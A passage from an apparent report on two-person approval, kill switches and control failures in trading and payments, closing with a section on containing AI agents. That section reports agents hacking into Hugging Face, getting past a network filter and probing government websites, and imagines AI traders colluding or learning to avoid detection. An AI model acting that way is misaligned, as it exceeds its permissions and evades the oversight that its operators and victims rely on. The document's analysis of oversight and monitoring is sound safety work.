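Suppose two people can operate the kill switch, and each can be reached in time with probability 0.9, independently of the other. If either can act alone, the stop fails only when neither can be reached, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so it works 99% of the time. If both must agree, it works only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time.

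The calculation reverses for an override. Suppose each of two approvers would independently accept a bad order 10% of the time. If the trader needs only one approval and can ask the second person after the first refuses, the bad order gets through 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19% of the time. If both must approve, it gets through 1% of the time.

| Who must act | A needed stop works | A bad order gets through |
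|---|---|---|
| One person, with no alternative | 90% | 10% |
| Either of two people | 99% | 19% |
| Both people | 81% | 1% |

Requiring two people to authorise an action makes it less likely to happen. This is useful for sending suspicious orders but harmful when someone needs to stop a faulty program.

Letting either person stop trading will cause more needless stops, which also cost money. Suppose a firm has one serious fault a year, and failing to stop trading costs it $50 million. The expected cost is $9.5 million a year if both people must agree to stop, and $500,000 if either can act alone. If letting either person act causes two extra needless stops a year, each would have to cost more than $4.5 million for the two-person rule to be cheaper. These figures are illustrative, and a needless stop could cost a firm with many customers a lot, but the difference in expected cost is large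 enough to leave considerable room for error.

The assumption of independence is more doubtful, because two people on the same desk may be in the same meeting or take the same bank holiday. If each is available 90% of the time, but for 5% of the time neither can be reached for a shared reason, a stop that either can trigger works about 95% of the time and one that needs both works about 85%. The gap is smaller than it would be if their absences were independent, but requiring both can never make the stop more reliable. The firm can recover much of the lost protection by choosing people in different offices with different working hours.

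Two-person approval of overrides also depends on the approvers checking independently. If both rely on the same wrong figure, the chance of a bad order getting through may be close to 10% again.

RTS 6 also requires compliance staff either to have direct access to the kill switch or to be in contact at all times with somebody who does. A firm that chooses the second option may unintentionally require two people for a stop that one could make, because a compliance officer who notices a fault has to telephone the person with access. ESMA similarly expects firms that use software from outside suppliers to be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent.

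### Shutting down and restarting

A firm could satisfy the wording of Article 12 with a switch that cancels existing orders but doesn't block new ones, so a runaway algorithm could keep sending them. The firm therefore also needs the shutdown arrangements that Article 14 requires in its business continuity plans. These plans must include a policy for using the kill switch and a way to manage the remaining orders and positions, and the firm must test them every year.

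The PRA expects trading stopped by a kill switch to resume only after a person intervenes. The firm's written procedure must identify who may restart it. The PRA doesn't ask for a similar list of people who may stop trading, which makes sense if stopping should be easier than restarting. RTS 6 has a narrower rule, under which the limit on repeated executions disables a program until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

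Neither rule requires a second person to approve the restart. A firm could designate the trader whose program had just failed, and that trader would have a strong incentive to believe the problem was over.

### What the exchange may do

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), known as RTS 7, sets the corresponding rules for exchanges. Exchanges must limit how many orders each member can send per second. They must also be able to suspend a member on their own initiative or at the request of the member, its clearing firm, the regulator or, where the clearing house's rules provide for it, the clearing house.

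The exchange also needs its own kill function. It can use this when a member asks for help because a technical fault prevents the member from deleting its orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or when the exchange or the regulator has already suspended the member.

After Knight's failure, Citadel wanted exchanges to have both the authority and the responsibility to block trading that appeared erroneous. RTS 7 clearly gives them the authority. The responsibility is less clear, because RTS 7 requires exchanges to be able to suspend a member but does not specify when they must do so. An exchange that suspected a fault like Knight's could suspend the firm and then cancel its waiting orders without having to prove that they were duplicates.

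Several parties can start this process, so the exchange may hear about a fault even if the trading firm's staff have missed it. But a clearing firm that asks for a suspension still needs somebody at the exchange to carry it out. The trading firm's own switch should usually be faster, and it can cover every exchange at once.

### When the algorithm uses AI

ESMA notes that RTS 6 doesn't specifically address AI, and that the EU's AI Act doesn't currently class algorithmic trading as a high-risk use. Firms therefore have to apply the existing trading rules. ESMA says firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, because their compliance staff must have a general understanding of how the algorithms work.

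A firm can't avoid the rules by having a trader approve each order. If a program has determined the price, timing or quantity, ESMA still treats the order as algorithmic trading. This is sensible, since a trader who approves hundreds of orders a day may add very little judgement.

Approving changes becomes harder when a program learns from new data. ESMA counts retraining a machine-learning component as a material change, and warns that small recalibrations can add up to a large untested change. Suppose a firm requires a new review when a program's typical position changes by more than 5%, and retraining increases that position by 1% each night. If the firm compares each version with the previous night's, it will never trigger a review, yet after 60 nights the position will be about 82% larger. Comparing each version with the last one a person approved would trigger a review after five nights.

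ESMA also notes that some firms use AI to produce trading signals, which ordinary algorithms then turn into orders, often with no human involved. It tells firms to consider the full range of possible signals when setting pre-trade limits. This is sensible because an order limit works whether or not anyone can explain the signal behind the order. ESMA has not proposed a separate approval process for these systems, but ESMA (2026) said it might update the briefing as technology develops.

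### How UK firms approve changes

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) gives some evidence of how firms apply RTS 6. It covered ten firms that trade mainly with their own money. Most had formal procedures for deploying algorithms, and in many cases several parts of the business had to approve a deployment. Firms released algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that staff watched closely. Several treated an existing algorithm as new when they moved it to another market.

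Some firms required a senior manager to approve every change, however small. The FCA listed this as good practice, and the rule removes arguments about which changes are material. But a manager who approves dozens of trivial changes a week may stop reading them.

Other firms had outdated policies or unclear deployment procedures. Some had not clearly defined who was responsible for the pre-trade controls, a serious gap because Article 15(6) depends on the right person deciding whether to release an order. The FCA asked two of the firms for formal attestations, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request.

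The review's findings on deployment are fairly encouraging, but the sample was small and the FCA started from the firms' self-assessments. The FCA mostly reported what "some" or "many" firms did, without numbers, and published no findings on kill switches or overrides. The review also created no new rules.

Two UK consultations were open in early October 2026. The FCA's *Supporting equity market transparency and considering market structure developments* (2026) proposes guidance on what exchanges should do during an outage, with comments due by 16 October and final changes planned for the first half of 2027. It would also move provisions of the UK version of RTS 7 into the FCA's own rulebook, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA Consults on Equity Market Transparency and Considers Market Structure Developments*. The other mainly concerns how firms report their trades. Its change to RTS 6 would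 remove short-selling flags from the records firms keep, according to the National Law Review's *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions*. That would not affect who may deploy, override or stop an algorithm.

### The American alternative

In the US, the CFTC considered regulating futures trading firms more directly but dropped the plan in 2020. It had proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) in December 2015 and revised it in November 2016, according to its *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020). Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Cancels and Replaces Proposed Regulation AT* (2020) explains that the rules would have put certain firms that traded their own money by algorithm under additional CFTC oversight. They would also have required some traders to register. The CFTC also wanted access to firms' source code, according to Eventus' *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT and Approves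 Electronic Trading Proposal* (2020).

Critics told the CFTC that the rules were too prescriptive and could duplicate existing controls, and that the benefits didn't justify the costs. They wanted any new rules to set out general principles. In June 2020 the commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw Regulation AT and 4–1 to propose three principles for exchanges in its place, according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020).

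The proposed principles would require exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruption from electronic trading, apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Greenberg Traurig notes that exchanges would not have to adopt particular controls and would not be automatically liable if a disruption still occurred. According to Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles*, the CFTC's examples of suitable practice included CME's kill switch and another exchange's automatic cancellation of orders when a heartbeat signal is lost.

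Commissioner Rostin Behnam voted against the principles. He asked whether they differed materially from the existing rules and warned that undefined terms might cause confusion, according to Mayer Brown's *CFTC Proposes New Risk Principles for Electronic Trading* (2020). A critical statement in the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2020) similarly noted that an existing principles-based regulation already required exchanges to maintain risk controls. This objection is strong because, if exchanges were already doing what the CFTC cited as good practice, the principles mainly gave them a reason to continue.

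Duplicated controls can be useful, despite the critics' complaint. Three of Infinium's own controls failed to stop its oil program, so another at the exchange could have helped. Duplication is wasteful when two controls rely on the same information, since they will probably fail together, but a firm and an exchange often have different information. The critics' objection to detailed rules was stronger, because technical rules go out of date. Firms also had good reason to worry about handing over source code that would be valuable to competitors.

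Principles for exchanges don't govern decisions made inside a trading firm. An exchange could have noticed Infinium's burst of oil orders, but it couldn't have known that the developer had skipped most of the firm's required back-testing. Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal* (2020) notes that for US shares, by contrast, the SEC's Market Access Rule puts duties on brokers. That rule doesn't require a second person to approve new code either. Under the CFTC's three principles, a futures firm could let a developer launch a program without anyone's approval. RTS 6 would at least require authorisation from someone senior management has designated, though a careless firm could designate the developer.

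## When a second approver fails: Citibank's Revlon payment and Two Sigma's trading models

On 11 August 2020 Citibank meant to pay interest to the lenders of Revlon, the cosmetics company, but accidentally sent them the loan's outstanding principal as well, about $900 million in all. Although the mistake happened in a payment system rather than a trading system, it is unusually useful for judging two-person authorisation because three people approved the payment and a court recorded what each of them believed. The public accounts of Knight's failure and of Citigroup's London trade contain much less of this kind of detail.

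### Three approvals for one payment

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan made to Revlon in 2016, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. In August 2020 five of the lenders were exchanging their shares of the loan for shares of a new one. They were owed interest up to the day of the exchange, and Revlon decided for convenience to pay interest to the other lenders too. The principal was not due until 2023.

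Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way of doing this. The easiest method, and perhaps the only one, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. Flexcube would then pay interest to every lender, and staff would direct the principal, about $894 million, to a "wash account" that kept the money inside the bank. Afterwards they could rebuild the loan with the remaining lenders.

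Flexcube sent any payment out by wire unless an employee suppressed the wire, because most of its transactions involved paying somebody else. Citibank's manual explained that to keep the principal in the bank, the employee had to set three fields, FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, to the wash account. The employee who entered the Revlon transaction set only PRINCIPAL.

Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required a "maker" to enter a payment, a "checker" to review it, and an "approver" to check the work of both. The maker and checker worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. All three wrongly believed that setting the PRINCIPAL field was enough, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *In Re: Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022), which took most of its facts from the trial judge's 2021 ruling.

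### Why all three agreed

The maker finished at 5:45 p.m. and e-mailed the checker that the principal was going to the wash account. The checker reviewed the entry and sent the approver a similar note. Both messages described what the team intended, and the PRINCIPAL field seemed to confirm it, but nobody tested whether Flexcube would send the principal to the wash account.

Someone who believes that one field controls the payment will look at that field, find it filled in correctly and approve, so it would be unfair to assume that the checker was careless. Another ten minutes on the same screen would probably not have helped, because anyone who thought the two unset fields were irrelevant would not have seen them as mistakes.

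The checker was also a team manager who had told the maker to start the work, so the two were hardly independent. The approver had the same misunderstanding, although he was more senior and in another country.

The correct entry was in the manual, so a checker who compared the two line by line would have found the error. But people may not open a manual for a procedure they think they know. A safer system would have shown how much money was about to leave the bank and compared that with what Revlon had sent. Revlon had sent only enough for the interest, so an extra $894 million would not have matched. Banks sometimes pay out money before receiving it, but the system could require separate approval for those payments.

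### Getting the money back

Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but the managers acting for other lenders refused to return more than $500 million. They had a strong incentive to refuse, because Revlon appeared to be deeply insolvent and Citibank had just paid in full a loan that was trading at 20% to 30% of face value.

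In February 2021 the trial court let the lenders keep the money under New York's "discharge-for-value" rule, which can protect a creditor who receives a mistaken payment of a debt it is owed. The appeal court overturned this in September 2022, holding that the loan managers had notice of the mistake and that the lenders were not yet entitled to repayment. The managers had good reason to be suspicious, because the loan agreement required Revlon to give written notice before repaying early, and shortly before the payment most of them had authorised a lawsuit claiming that Revlon was insolvent by as much as $1.71 billion.

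Citibank won the appeal 25 months after the payment. In the meantime, according to Loeb & Loeb (2022), the banks that administer loans, along with their lawyers, began adding clauses requiring lenders to return erroneous payments. These clauses are sensible, but they help only after the approvals have failed, and a trading firm usually has no equivalent.

### The arithmetic of a shared mistake

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% of errors get past both. If a shared misunderstanding makes both miss the error in 5% of cases, and each still misses 10% independently in the other 95%, then 5.95% get through (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595). The table applies these rates to 1,000 errors and adds a third checker, as in Citibank's procedure.

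| Number of checkers | Errors missed if independent | Errors missed with a 5% shared misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 145 |
| Two | 10 | 60 |
| Three | 1 | 51 |

With the shared misunderstanding, one checker misses more than 100 errors because the 50 misunderstood cases come on top of the ordinary mistakes. Holding each checker's overall miss rate at 10% instead makes little difference, because two checkers together still miss about 5.3% of errors.

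The third checker catches only about nine more errors, and adding more checkers with the same misunderstanding cannot bring the number missed below 50. If clearer software or better training halved the shared misunderstandings to 2.5%, two checkers would miss about 35 errors instead of 60. That would catch nearly three times as many additional errors as the third checker does.

The 5% figure is invented, and a bank would struggle to measure the real one. An average could also mislead the bank, because shared misunderstandings probably cluster in unusual transactions. Citibank's staff may have handled thousands of ordinary wires correctly under the six-eye procedure, but for a transaction that depended on the two forgotten fields, three people offered almost no more protection than one.

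Each checker might also be less careful because the other is there. If each misses 30% of errors instead of 10%, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, about the same as one careful checker working alone.

### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citibank's parent company, Citigroup, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 after another double check failed. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a reprint of a Financial Times report, describes how this happened.

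A check for possible sanctions violations had stopped four payments totalling $280. Citigroup soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system, and the technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but didn't. A second official checked the transaction and also missed the error.

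A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the payment 90 minutes after it was posted. Citigroup reversed it several hours later, and no money left the bank. Citigroup said its controls would have stopped the money from leaving, which is plausible for such a large sum, but the reversal meant those controls weren't tested.

The third employee caught the mistake by looking at different information. Someone checking the bank's balances can see that the total is impossible without knowing about the backup screen or its zeros. The size of the mistake also helped. If the customer had received $280,000 instead of $280, the balances might have looked normal.

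An automatic limit would have been better still, because no genuine payment of $81 trillion exists for it to block by mistake.

According to an internal report seen by the Financial Times, Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 the year before. In each case, the bank processed the wrong amount but could recover the money. Several former regulators and bank risk managers told the newspaper that such large near misses were unusual in US banking. Banks don't have to report them to regulators, so there is no comprehensive public data to test this. The figures also don't include how many errors Citigroup's second checkers caught, so they don't show how often double-checking fails.

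### Making the second check different

Blind re-entry can make a second check more independent. The second person enters the details from the original request without seeing the first entry, and the computer compares the two. The second person therefore has to read the request, which they could skip if they only had to click to approve an amount already on the screen.

Blind re-entry is good at catching slips because two people are unlikely to mistype the same digit. With Citigroup's $280 payment, it would have caught the error if the second person had typed 280 into an empty box, but not if both people had used the backup screen and left the zeros in place, because their entries would have matched.

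Having a checker enter the payment independently would probably have failed in the Revlon case. The checker would have read the same instruction, set only the PRINCIPAL field and produced an identical entry, and the match might have made the approver more confident.

A misunderstanding like Citibank's calls for a check of how much money would leave the bank. Before seeing the entry, the second person could work out the correct amount from Revlon's instruction, which in this case was the interest alone. The software could then calculate how much the entry would send and reject it if the two amounts differed. This works even if neither person understands the three fields, as long as the software calculates that amount from the same settings it uses to make the payment.

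A trading firm could do something similar when it changes a limit or a model. The person proposing the change would explain what it should do, and the approver would run the new version on a sample of orders and compare the results with that explanation.

These checks take longer than clicking "approve", so a firm can't sensibly use them for every payment or change. They suit large amounts, rare procedures and screens that staff seldom use. Both Citibank mistakes involved a workaround for something the software didn't handle well, so using a workaround would be a reasonable trigger for a fuller check.

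### Two Sigma's unlocked parameters

Three people at Citibank wrongly approved the Revlon payment. At Two Sigma, a New York firm that manages investment funds with computer models, an employee could change how a live model traded without needing anyone's approval, according to a January 2025 SEC order.

The models relied on parameters, which are numbers that help determine what a model buys and sells. Two Sigma kept some of these in a database that staff could alter directly. Suppose a reviewer approves a model that can put at most 2% of a fund into one company, and the database stores that limit. If somebody later changes the limit to 6%, the model can take positions three times as large. Another review of the code would not catch this, because the code has not changed.

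Two Sigma employees had recognised the weakness by March 2019, but the firm did not address it until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. As a result, the funds made investments they would not otherwise have made, which left some better off and others worse off. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that were harmed and agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties, which also covered a separate breach of whistleblower protection rules.

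The four-year delay is harder to excuse than the original design. A research firm has good reasons to let its staff change parameters quickly, and it may trust them. But once employees pointed out that anyone with access could alter a live model, the firm was relying on everyone with access to be honest and careful.

Two Sigma's employee could change the models' live parameters without anyone's approval, so better approvers would not have helped. The firm needed to remove direct access to those parameters and route changes through software that required a second person's approval, except for reducing a model's positions or turning it off. Restricting database access would not have prevented Citibank's error, because the payment went through all the required steps. Adding another approver after every failure will therefore sometimes address the wrong problem.

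European law requires authorisation for substantial updates to trading algorithms, but an employee who can write directly to the live system can still skip that step. A firm can test for this by asking a technician to try to make an unapproved change. If the change takes effect, the system does not enforce the authorisation requirement.

A firm that can't lock its parameters immediately can compare the live values with the last approved ones every night. This check is similar to comparing the code on Knight's eight servers, but it must continue after installation. A bad change could remain in place for up to a day, which is too long for a fast trading program but much better than months. If staff legitimately change hundreds of parameters a day, they may miss an unauthorised change among the alerts.

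### Bithumb's missing approval

Bithumb, South Korea's second-largest crypto exchange, made a much larger mistake on 6 February 2026. An employee paying out prizes from a promotion entered the amount in bitcoin instead of won. Bithumb credited 249 customers with 620,000 bitcoin, worth about $41 billion, instead of the intended 620,000 won, or about $420. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Bithumb mistakenly records 620,000 bitcoin token payout, exposes internal structural flaws* (2026) quotes the exchange's promise to fix "missing processes" so that a payout would need at least two levels of approval.

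The employee's entry could create balances for coins Bithumb didn't have because, like other large crypto exchanges, Bithumb keeps customers' coins in its own wallets and records their trades in an internal ledger. It held about 42,600 bitcoin for customers and owned only 175 itself, according to *Bithumb promises payback to users hit by system mishap* (Yoon, 2026).

Bithumb made the payout at about 7 p.m., noticed the mistake at 7:20 and blocked the affected accounts at 7:35. By then some customers had sold 1,788 bitcoin, pushing the price on the exchange down by as much as 17%, according to The Korea Herald's *Beyond a ‘fat finger’*. Bithumb recovered 99.7% of the coins before anyone could sell or transfer them, and later recovered most of the rest. By June it had paid users about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation (Lee, 2026, *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6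 mil. compensation*).

A second approver, the promised remedy, might have caught the mistake but could also have missed it. The error was in the unit, so the approver would have seen the expected figure of 620,000, and somebody approving a routine promotion could easily have looked only at the number. Citigroup's London trader was similarly reassured by a familiar 58 million.

A hard block on paying out more bitcoin than Bithumb owned would have been more reliable. The payout was more than 3,500 times Bithumb's holding, so even a crude limit would have rejected it. Upbit, the country's largest crypto exchange, says that since 2017 it has blocked payouts of coins it doesn't hold, and that it pays promotional rewards from coins set aside in advance. A second approver could then concentrate on smaller mistakes, such as an erroneous payout of 100 bitcoin, which Bithumb had enough bitcoin to make.

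Bithumb also had earlier warnings. Its chief executive told the National Assembly that the exchange had already made two very small mistaken payouts and had then changed its system, but the changes didn't prevent this one. Financial News (2026) traced the error to a basic failure of internal controls during a system upgrade. There was also a well-known precedent from 2018, when an employee at Samsung Securities, a Korean broker, entered a dividend in shares instead of cash. This created shares that didn't exist, and the recipients sold some of them.

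South Korea's financial regulator inspected the major exchanges after the payout. It found that all of them held at least as much crypto as their books showed, but had broad weaknesses in how they reconciled customers' assets and handled high-risk manual transactions, according to MLex's *South Korea tightens crypto-exchange controls after Bithumb mistaken payout* (2026). The regulator responded with measures including real-time checks of recorded balances against actual holdings, set out in the Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026). These checks should help exchanges notice such a mistake sooner than the 20 minutes Bithumb took. To prevent the sales, an exchange has to run the comparison before it credits customers, because they can start selling as soon as the coins appear in their accounts.

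## Applying the trading safeguards to AI agents and other automated systems

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions to reach a goal, such as booking a holiday or trading shares. Officials at the Bank of England have been asking for several years whether the safeguards used in automated trading would contain AI agents. So far they have mostly given advice and raised open questions.

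### What the Bank of England would carry over

Jonathan Hall sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for risks to the whole financial system. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) gave his personal views on trading programs built on neural networks, which learn from large amounts of data in ways that people find hard to interpret. He had not seen such programs choose their own strategies in the market, so he imagined two.

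The trading program "Val" buys what looks cheap and sells what looks expensive. Hall feared that a tiny change in prices might flip its signal from "buy" to "strong sell". A supervisor would struggle to tell whether Val had made an error or had found real information in the prices. More training would reduce this problem but not remove it, so Hall wanted stop limits inside the program and a person outside it with a kill switch. The manager who deployed Val would remain responsible for what it did.

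These safeguards carry over well, because a position limit stops Val's buying whether or not anyone understands the reason for it.

The trading program "Flo" predicts what other traders will do. It might learn that it earns most when markets are unstable, and so make a shock worse, perhaps without exceeding any limit. Hall cited simulations in which AI traders learned to collude without being told to. He suggested training Flo on the regulators' rulebook, then testing whether it valued compliance or had only learned not to get caught. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that he was still warning about collusion in November 2026.

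Hall also noted that similar stop-loss rules can make many firms sell at once, as portfolio insurance did in 1987. A firm that adopts "stop limits" for an AI trader needs to decide whether they will sell positions, which would add to the selling, or only block new purchases, which wouldn't.

The FPC as a whole has been more cautious. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) argued that firms could each manage their own risks well and still destabilise a market together, because none allows for the combined effect of their trades. The committee chose to monitor the risk before deciding on new measures. A year later it still found little evidence of advanced AI in core trading, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). Firms thought these systems were too unpredictable to justify the gains. The committee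 expected that to change, and asked the Bank and the FCA to look at agents in payments and markets.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, went further in June, asking in *Agents of change* (2026) whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She also thought it unrealistic to keep a person involved in everything an agent does. Seers (2026) described the speech as a potential shift, since the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient. But Breeden raised the market-wide switch as a subject for research, and the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote in September that understanding, testing and "credible points of intervention" had to come before regulation, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*.

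A kill switch for AI trading alone would require an exchange to identify which orders came from the faulty models, but the exchange sees only the orders. An ordinary circuit breaker avoids this problem by stopping everyone, and may be the better tool in a market meltdown.

The Bank and the FCA also run a consortium of people from banks, technology companies and universities. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record several objections that members raised in February, including that agents might act too fast for kill switches and circuit breakers, and that shutting down one system might also block payments across the financial system. Some members doubted that AI trading posed new risks compared with earlier algorithms, but others pointed to its scale and said it might not respond the same way twice.

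Speed is a strong objection to a kill switch that a person has to trigger. But it applied equally to Knight's router in 2012, and an automatic limit would have been fast enough there. The payments objection is harder to answer, because stopping some systems causes harm.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June describe a four-step approach to AI failures from one of the consortium's workshops. A firm would identify the type of failure, detect how it showed up, work out the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and apply controls prepared in advance to contain it. This order is sensible for planning, but during an incident containment should come first. A firm that followed the steps in sequence would leave the system running while it diagnosed the fault, as Knight did.

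### The AI Act's stop button and double confirmation

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including by stopping them. The high-risk list includes systems that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or identify them from their faces. As ESMA noted, it doesn't include algorithmic trading.

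Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The safe-state requirement forces the developer to think about what the system should do when it stops, which requiring only a kill switch would not. But Article 14 doesn't require the stop to trigger automatically, so the button helps only if somebody is watching and recognises the fault.

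The same article has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The law therefore requires a second person before anyone acts on the system's output but not to stop the system, which is the right arrangement here and in trading.

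The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exemption is a serious weakness because police and border authorities are probably among the main users of this technology, and their mistakes can deprive people of their liberty.

Requiring two people to check a match separately is valuable, but if both see the same blurred photograph beside a 97% match score, they may both trust the score. Their agreement would be stronger evidence that the match is correct if the second person couldn't see the score or the first person's answer.

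The biometric rule was due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that came into force that July postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates.

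### What staging would have changed at CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers and crashed about 8.5 million of them, by Microsoft's estimate. The crashes disrupted banking and payment services, among others. CrowdStrike prevented further damage by withdrawing the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed computers couldn't download the correction, and technicians had to repair them by hand. A trading kill switch has a similar limit, because it stops new orders but can leave a firm holding unwanted shares.

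The update contained new rules for detecting attacks. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published the following month, the rules used 21 input values, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. CrowdStrike released its main software in stages but sent detection rules to everyone at once.

If CrowdStrike had staged the release by sending the rules to 1% of the 8.5 million affected computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed. The crashes were immediate and easy to count, so software could have stopped the release without waiting for a person. Staging works only if the fault appears in the first group before the next group receives the update, which is why it did little to protect Knight.

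A second person reading the rules might not have helped. CrowdStrike's automatic validator had passed them because it was also written for 21 inputs, and a reviewer using the same specification would probably have made the same assumption. Loading the rules on one ordinary Windows computer would very probably have exposed the fault. The most useful second check would have been release software that blocked any release until that test had passed.

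Security companies have more reason than most to release updates quickly. Breeden warns that attackers can study a patch, work out which weakness it fixes, and attack computers that don't have it yet. But a company could send an update to 1% of computers, wait 15 minutes, send it to another 10%, wait 45 minutes, and then send it to the rest, which would get it only an hour late. It could shorten the waits if an attack were already under way.

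Consortium members told the Bank of England that outside suppliers often change AI models at short notice and that the firms using them have little control over this. Staging should help here too, but a worse model is unlikely to crash. It may work normally for weeks until an unusual request exposes the change, which is closer to Knight's case than to CrowdStrike's. The first stage therefore needs to deliberately include rare and difficult requests as well as ordinary traffic.

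### Who stopped OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that models it was testing had acted on their own and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, according to LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns*. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) said that this and similar incidents reinforced its calls for financial firms to prepare for AI-related cyber and operational risks.

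The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and coverage in Fortune, the victim, Hugging Face, gave the first public warning on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. Containment began a week after the intrusion had ended.

OpenAI then slowed its own development. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it described a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on its new model, Astra, where it didn't meet strengthened controls.

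In September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the broader pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. It also reported that OpenAI would resume training only once the company was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

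OpenAI could stop quickly once it decided to, because it owned the systems and needed nobody's permission. A company that trains models can also usually save a run and continue later, so a pause mainly wastes time and leaves computers idle. OpenAI paused everything while it investigated, as Knight should have done with its router.

The restart condition was much weaker than the stop, because OpenAI wanted to resume and would itself decide whether it was confident enough. Nasdaq's kill switch rule at least required a firm to explain to an outsider why resuming was safe, and the SEC made Knight accept an independent consultant's review of its controls. An outside reviewer with power to delay the restart would have strengthened OpenAI's condition, provided the reviewer could see the test results as well as the company's summary of them.

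### Testing five conditions that helped in trading

Trading safeguards have worked best when the firm could count something in real time, when someone outside the firm controlled access to the market, and when trading stopped automatically. It also helped if the firm could tolerate being stopped and could not restart on impulse. How well AI agents meet these conditions varies widely with what they do.

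Each action by an agent that trades or makes payments has a value in money, so a limit can be set on the total. If a household's shopping agent has a limit of $500 a week, the bank can reject any payment that would exceed it. The actions of an agent that writes software or manages files are harder to measure. A limit of 100 actions a minute would interrupt a harmless search through thousands of documents but allow a single command that deletes a company's records. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring challenges, speed and excessive trust among five features of AI that could amplify financial risks.

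Ordinary software can still count an agent's actions if they all pass through it and the agent can't alter it. In June the co-chairs asked consortium members about such "execution boundaries", which separate a model's unpredictable reasoning from the actions that follow. Software at the boundary could allow unlimited searches, cap the number of e-mails and block deletions. This is the closest equivalent to a pre-trade control, although somebody has to decide in advance which actions are dangerous.

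AI agents often have no outside gatekeeper. Every order to trade on the NYSE has to pass through the exchange, but an agent with internet access can reach millions of websites, and no single site can monitor everything it does. Payments are again the exception, since they pass through banks and card networks. A company that provides a model over the internet has some of an exchange's power, because it can cut off a customer's agent. But when a company runs its own agents, as OpenAI did, it can't act as an outside check on them, and it can't cut off a customer who has downloaded an open model. Breeden says open models may lag the best closed ones by only four to eight months, so the lack of a gatekeeper will not be limited to weak systems.

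Automatic triggers work where the rule is clear. A test environment that is supposed to have no outside contact has a limit of zero, so software can block any attempted connection and stop the run. Triggers are much less reliable when they depend on judging whether an agent is doing something dangerous. Suppose a company's agents perform a million tasks a day, of which ten are dangerous. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will raise about 1,009 alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred will be real. An alarm from such a monitor should therefore pause only the task concerned, while a breach of a clear limit can justify stopping every agent.

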